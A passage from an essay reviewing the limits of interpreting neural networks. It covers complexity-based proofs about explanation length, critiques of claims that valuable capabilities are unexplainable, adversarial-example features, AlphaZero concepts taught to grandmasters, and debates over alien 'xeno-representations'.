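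The test gives a precise way to say that two accounts differ only in detail, but it has limits as a solution to the problem of uniqueness. It compares models, whereas the 45,543 interpretations are all of a single model. Making the variants also requires already knowing which parts of a model matter for the task, and the ambiguity arose in finding those parts. The test's measure of similarity is linear, and the researchers note that it may miss more complicated shapes in the activations.

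### How short a complete explanation can be

Even if a model has a single explanation that is easy to find, that explanation may be too long to read. The usual mathematical measure of such length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

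The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant. However, no general method can compute the complexity. Finding a short program shows that it is low, but it may still be low if we don't find one.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) describes the Complexity Gap Theorem, a 2025 result that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. For example, suppose the shortest program that reproduces a model's behaviour is a million bits long. A 1,000-bit explanation that gave the right output for every input would itself be a shorter program, which contradicts the assumption.

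"Simpler than the model" therefore has to mean simpler than the shortest program with the same behaviour, which may be much shorter than the list of weights. For example, the unit with weights 3, 5 and 7 has an exact explanation, "at least two of the three", that includes none of its weights. The theorem also doesn't establish how many inputs the simpler explanation gets wrong. It might fail on half of them, or only on a few nonsense strings that nobody will ever type.

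Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the picture. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The model works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can read its explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Complete faithfulness is a very strict condition here. Anyone with the explanation must be able to compute the probability of every output for every input, as precisely as they like. Instead of defining readability, Suzuki and Wang use the fact that a readable explanation has to be reasonably short. They measure performance by surprise, the number of bits it takes to encode the right answer using the model's probabilities. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, the surprise is 0 bits, and if it gives it a probability of 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits. Apart from small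 terms, their inequality is

average surprise + length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answer, given the question.

An explanation that allows anyone to compute the model's probabilities can be treated as part of a program. Given those probabilities, a few extra bits are enough to pick out the right answer. The explanation and the extra bits together turn the question into the answer, so their combined length can't be shorter than the shortest program that does this.

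The complexity on the right is that of the answers, not of the rule that generates them. Suzuki and Wang show that the rule's complexity would not work in its place. For example, a coin's chance of landing heads might be very close to one half but have a billion patternless decimal places. The exact rule would be enormously complex, yet the explanation "it's a fair coin" would predict almost as well.

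The inequality is weak for a single question. Suppose a program gives the telephone number for any name in a directory, and each number is ten random digits. A number has a complexity of about 33 bits, so a perfect program needs an explanation of at least that length, which is about the length of a short word. The bound for one question can't be much larger than the length of the answer, because a program can always print the answer. But the same reasoning applies to many questions at once, so if the directory has a million names, any complete explanation of the program needs about 33 million bits, or four megabytes.

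This argument does not depend on weighted sums. A neural network, a list of rules and a clerk with a filing cabinet would all need those four megabytes to give the right numbers. This supports the view that, at least for factual knowledge, any system as capable as a language model would be just as complicated.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. They want rules for AI to be written on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. This seems right for complete explanations in their sense, but few people expect that much. A doctor can explain how the heart works without being able to predict every beat. Readability also depends on more than length, since anyone can look up a number in a long directory. The theorem rules out a short, complete account of a model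 that contains a lot of information, but it allows a long one that is well organised and accurate throughout.

### Whether the valuable capabilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng draws a much stronger conclusion, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones people cannot explain. Cheng argues that if someone fully explained a language model, a set of readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. These rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules obtained by interviewing human experts. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption that it was fully explained.

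The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The systems that proved weak used rules that people wrote from interviews with experts. The rules in the argument would come from a language model and, by assumption, would reproduce everything it does. They would be exactly as capable as the model, so there is no contradiction. The history of expert systems shows that experts could not put all their knowledge into rules, but such rules may still exist.

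Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the rules fail to capture some of a model's capabilities, not that they fail to capture all the valuable ones. Arithmetic and geography are already counterexamples to that stronger claim. Both are valuable, and researchers have partly explained how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers and how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question about Dallas. These explanations are good enough to predict how an intervention will change the answer.

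Cheng also argues that no number of discrete rules can capture quantities that depend on one another continuously, and that a language model's parameters are such quantities. The argument is illustrated with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, in which a master butcher, Cook Ding, adjusts every cut to the angle of his wrist, the sharpness of the blade and the gap between the bones. The best value of each depends on all the others.

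This part of the argument concerns weighted sums most directly, and it depends on what counts as a rule. If a rule must be an if-then statement about separate cases, Cheng is right that rules describe continuous relations badly. But people also read formulas. Newton's law of gravitation describes in one line how all the planets pull on one another at every moment, although solving it for many planets takes a lot of computation. Listing the behaviour of a weighted sum case by case could take an endless table, while w·x + b describes it exactly. Cheng regards formulas too as discrete approximations to a continuous reality. That may be true of physics, but a language model runs on digital computers, whose numbers have a limited number of digits, so an exact description of its arithmetic already exists. That description is hard to read because it is long and lacks labels.

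Cheng argues that a language model cannot explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But that theorem concerns which statements about arithmetic a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a system from containing or producing a complete description of itself. For example, programmers have long written short programs that print their own code.

The paper's practical advice is more modest than its title. Cheng still sees a use for interpretability research, and recommends that it narrow the most dangerous blind spots and build up local knowledge of causes instead of aiming for a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang give nearly the same advice, based on a valid proof.

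## 2019 to 2026: features that may match no human concept

An explanation can be short, unique and quick to compute, and still be useless to someone who lacks the concepts it relies on. The proofs about explanation do not cover this case, because they concern running time and length, not whether a person could understand the terms. Evidence on whether networks use features that people cannot understand comes mainly from two experiments, one with image classifiers and one with a chess program.

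### Patterns that look like noise

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong answer. For example, a classifier may call a photograph of a dog a cat after someone changes its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifier is often responding to real patterns that people cannot see. Many researchers had thought such mistakes were accidents of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

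"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. If the two classes are labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input.

Suppose the shape of the ears has the right sign in 80% of pictures, and a faint texture has the right sign in 90%. If a right sign counts as 1 and a wrong sign as −1, the ears average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the texture averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An adversary who can invisibly reverse the texture, but not the ears, can push the texture's average down to −1, while the ears stay at 0.6. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't favor the ears for being harder to alter.

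To find out whether real pictures contain such textures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the new picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

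In one version, each class had a fixed wrong label, so every dog was labelled a cat and every cat a bird. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The web version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* reports that the new classifier was right 44% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. When the wrong labels were random, accuracy was about 63%, compared with about 95% after ordinary training. The invisible changes must therefore contain information that also distinguishes normal cats from normal dogs.

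The researchers also did roughly the reverse, starting with a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. They built pictures that produced nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer as the originals did. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that resisted adversarial changes fairly well. When they built the pictures with an ordinary classifier instead, the newly trained classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

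### What the invisible patterns prove

Gabriel Goh objected that a feature can be useful and fragile without containing any invisible information. For example, the sum of a visible, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets both definitions. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but reply that it can't explain the experiment, because an adversary would have changed only the useless part, and a classifier trained on the altered images would fail on normal photographs.

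Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns. A classifier trained on his examples learns nothing that works on normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so their explanation covers only some adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether the invisible patterns are useful in general or only to classifiers trained on labels. The patterns were much less useful than ordinary ones to networks that learned from the same pictures in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts. The paper concludes that they are more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They therefore tell us less about cats, but any explanation of a classifier that relies on them still has to mention them.

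Ilyas and colleagues argue that tools favouring explanations people find natural will hide these patterns, so an explanation can't be both natural and faithful unless training discourages the model from using the patterns. Their work is good evidence that a network can use features people do not recognise. It is weaker evidence that people cannot understand those features, because people may just be unable to see them. People cannot see the ultraviolet markings on flowers that guide bees, but they can photograph the markings and understand their purpose.

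### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became stronger than any human player, so it may have concepts that chess players lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such concepts and teach them to people.

They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse one it had considered. For each pair, they looked for a vector v whose dot product with the activations was higher along the better continuation, while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) for the better continuation and (1, 1, 3) for the worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) separates them, with dot products of 3 and 1. The vector (1, 5, 0) also separates them, with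 dot products of 8 and 6, but its absolute values sum to 6 instead of 1. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

A vector that separates two continuations may not correspond to anything a player would call an idea, so the researchers kept only vectors that passed two tests. To test novelty, they extracted the main directions of variation from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and kept a vector if AlphaZero's directions could rebuild it more accurately than the human ones could. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then played better in other positions of the same kind.

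Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists the four leading grandmasters in the human study as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players first looked for the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They never received a name or verbal definition for any concept. All four did better on the new positions, though by different amounts.

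This is direct evidence that people can learn a concept from a network's activations before anyone has a word for it. But four players are too few to reliably estimate how much people improve. Some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions, or from realising that the obvious move was usually wrong.

The teachability test also limits what we can conclude from the study about concepts people cannot learn. Schut and colleagues removed the vectors that another network could not learn from examples, which may have included the strangest ones. Chess is a favourable case too, because the grandmasters already shared the board, the rules and the goal with AlphaZero. People might not have such obvious common ground with a language model.

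### The case for xeno-representations

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, then the xeno-representations are whatever remains:

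X = M \ H.

They do not count a concept as alien just because it is new or because a language has no word for it. A mermaid is easy to understand because it combines a woman and a fish. English lacks Russian's separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can still see the difference.

They argue mathematically that such representations can exist. If activations are real numbers, a layer has infinitely many possible states, and every set of states counts as a possible property. We can list all finite descriptions from shortest to longest, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every set of states. Some properties therefore have no description. On a real computer the number of states is finite, but the number of properties is still enormous. Even ten on-off units have 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits.

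This argument also applies to a dimmer switch. Its dial has infinitely many positions, so some sets of positions are indescribable, but nobody would say the switch has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show whether a model uses any of the indescribable ones.

The better argument for features that match no human concept concerns how researchers search. Probes and Network Dissection start from concepts that people supply, and researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how readable their features are. These methods will mostly find familiar concepts even if models contain many others. This criticism is fair, but it only removes a reason for thinking that alien features are rare and does not show that any exist.

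They also describe how training could create such features. Programs trained together on a shared task can develop codes that work almost perfectly but are hard for people to interpret. Programs that start with ordinary language can drift away from it when training rewards only task success. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the programs' internal categories could change along with their messages. This is plausible, but an unfamiliar code can also stand for familiar things, as a cipher does.

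### How to look for one

Pierucci and colleagues propose to begin with the model instead of a human concept. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a range of inputs.
- Changing it has a consistent effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe its meaning give weak or unstable answers, although the structure itself is stable.

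One recommended test for an effect is to compare the intervention with random changes of the same size and check that it does not simply make the text less fluent. Researchers should look for candidate features in one dataset and test them on another, using a procedure fixed in advance. They can then compare how well two statistical models fit the results, one with an effect specific to the candidate and one with only general disruption.

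These are sensible controls, but the third condition is too broad. The unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles would probably meet all three, since it is stable, it affects later layers, and no single label fits it. Yet it probably represents two familiar features in superposition.

All the paper's examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical, and some do not fit its definition. An "echoid", for instance, makes distant words more likely to share a letter, and the researchers admit that people could describe this completely. In another example, they imagine moving a model's activation gradually from "love" to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and finding a stable meaning halfway. They accept that the halfway point means nothing unless the model uses it. The weekday experiments give a reason to expect that models often won't use such points, since Llama-3.1-8B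 treated most points between two days as one day or the other.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a concept alien if a model uses it but nobody could translate it into human terms, even with effort and good explanations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by the causal steps inside it, and they write that this whole project may be flawed if a model relies heavily on alien concepts.

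They therefore propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture on which they think the field depends. The strong version claims that "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" is "human-understandable". The weak version claims this only for "most important behaviour". Both versions apply to an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class".

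The physicist David Deutsch proposed the idea by analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people, given enough time and tools such as notebooks, can likewise understand anything that another intelligence understands.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They also leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to later work, and without one the principle is hard to test. If someone found a concept that people could not learn, a defender of the principle could say the model belonged to a higher class.

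The analogy with computers also leaves out the difference between simulating a network and understanding it. A person with a pencil and enough time could simulate a network perfectly by doing every multiplication, but this would not explain anything. The principle requires understanding that goes beyond simulation, which the theory of computation does not provide.

The field also probably does not need even the weak version. Suppose people could understand only a tenth of what a model does. Finding that tenth would still be worthwhile if it included how the model decides to refuse a request. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that a complete explanation would be impossible if important concepts were alien.

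Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe other limits on explanations. A good explanation depends on what its readers already know and what they want to do with it, so no single level of detail is best. Every method also relies on assumptions, such as the one behind sparse autoencoders that features are sparse directions. Finally, an explanation of a network may not explain a product built around it, because the product might combine several models, search the web or store information elsewhere.

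### Complex systems and tacit knowledge

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is much less optimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Hiscott compare networks to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour depends on weak, nonlinear interactions between huge numbers of parts. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron.

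Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we know more than we can tell". A driver who picks one parking space over another often can't say why, because many small influences contributed to the choice. They think a model's decisions may be similar, and that nobody has shown that its reasoning consists of steps people can grasp.

The argument from size is that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, where failures are often most dangerous. This is an informal version of the limits on description length, and like them it allows many short explanations of different parts of the model.

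The comparison with tacit knowledge is less convincing. Polanyi's phrase is about what people can report about themselves, and an outside observer may be able to explain what they cannot. Most cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance, but a physicist can explain that they steer into the fall. Researchers can also repeat a network's run exactly, which nobody can do with a driver's decision. Smith's chess program shows that knowledge can be tacit and still have a simple explanation.

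Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of interpretability research. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, the sentences that most activated one unit had a clear theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of units that seemed to perform one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the group did worse when the task's format changed slightly. These cases show that labels often fail outside the data they were based on, but not that better labels are impossible. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent", which seems too harsh given that researchers have since used interventions to predict how models would answer.

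Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, and changes those patterns to steer the model. This method also reads the model's internal representations, but at a higher level, so the disagreement is largely about which parts to study. A reader objects in a comment below the article that the method still assumes concepts are directions that researchers can define in advance. If models have alien concepts, representation engineering would miss them too.

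### Categories that researchers bring with them

Even a successful explanation may reflect the researchers' categories more than the model's. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people have to divide a network into objects and categories before they can explain it, and may then mistake those categories for the model's own. They borrow the term "inscription error" for this mistake.

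Their main example is Anthropic's attribution graph for a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic's researchers grouped features by hand and gave the groups names such as "say a capital". The graph would have been very hard to follow without them, so part of what looks like the model's reasoning came from people.

A category can come from people and still be tested. Anthropic's researchers chose the label "Texas", and they used it to predict correctly what swapping in the California features would do. If the category were purely invented, there would be no reason to expect correct predictions from it. But an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, and thousands of different interpretations of a tiny network can pass the same tests. A successful prediction shows that a category captures something about the model, but another set of categories might predict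 equally well.

Pafla and colleagues prefer explanations that people can act on. They imagine a clinic that sends a patient with chest pain to a heart specialist if a score reaches 2. An abnormal heart trace adds 1, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. An older patient with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. If the troponin result then comes back high, the score rises to 2.5, and the staff can see that this result changed the decision. A chatbot can also give fluent reasons, but nobody can be sure that changing one fact will affect its answer in the way those reasons suggest.

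Pafla and colleagues argue that giving the chatbot more information about the situation helps only if that information lets the system take part in what people are doing and lets them check and correct the system. They limit their claim to chatbots in everyday use and accept that examining a model's internals can help experts find faults. Their standard does not require every feature to have a familiar name, and a control for an unnamed feature might be more useful to the clinic than a named feature whose effects nobody can predict.

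### Telling a nameless feature from no feature

A direction in a language model that nobody can label might be a feature that people do not understand, a mixture of several features they do understand, or an arbitrary direction with no meaning.

The usual definition of a representation gives little help with features that may match no human concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property Z if they contain information about Z, if the model uses this information, and if changing the activations can make the model treat an input without Z as if it had Z. All three tests require researchers to know which inputs have Z. Researchers could define Z as "whatever makes this direction active", but then even a random direction would contain perfect information about its own Z.

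Intervening on a direction, by changing a model's activations along it, also cannot prove that the direction is a single new feature. A random direction usually overlaps slightly with many real features, so a large enough change along it will affect the output. Comparing the tested direction's effect with those of random directions helps rule out that it is arbitrary. It could also be a mixture of features, so researchers can check whether known features, added together, produce the same effect. But they can only check features they have already found, so a mixture of two undiscovered but ordinary features would still look like something new.

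Training a second network to predict when the direction is active is not enough either. Even a random direction's activation is a fixed function of the input, so another network may be able to learn it. The experiment with mislabelled pictures avoided this problem by testing the new classifier on the correct labels of normal photographs, which did not depend on the first classifier. The chess study had a similar outside check, since a good move helps win the game whether or not anyone can name the idea behind it.

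A similar experiment on a language model would need a task whose answers researchers can check independently. They could strengthen the unnamed feature in some training examples and weaken it in others, then test whether a new model learns something from the difference that helps on ordinary text. If it does, the feature contains real information. The researchers could then show people the same examples, without a label, and test whether they do better on new ones. If people also improve, they have learned an unfamiliar concept, as the grandmasters seem to have done.

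If the new model improves and people do not, the feature is real but those people have not grasped it. They might have succeeded with more time, better examples or an instrument that made the pattern visible, so their failure cannot prove that nobody could learn the concept.
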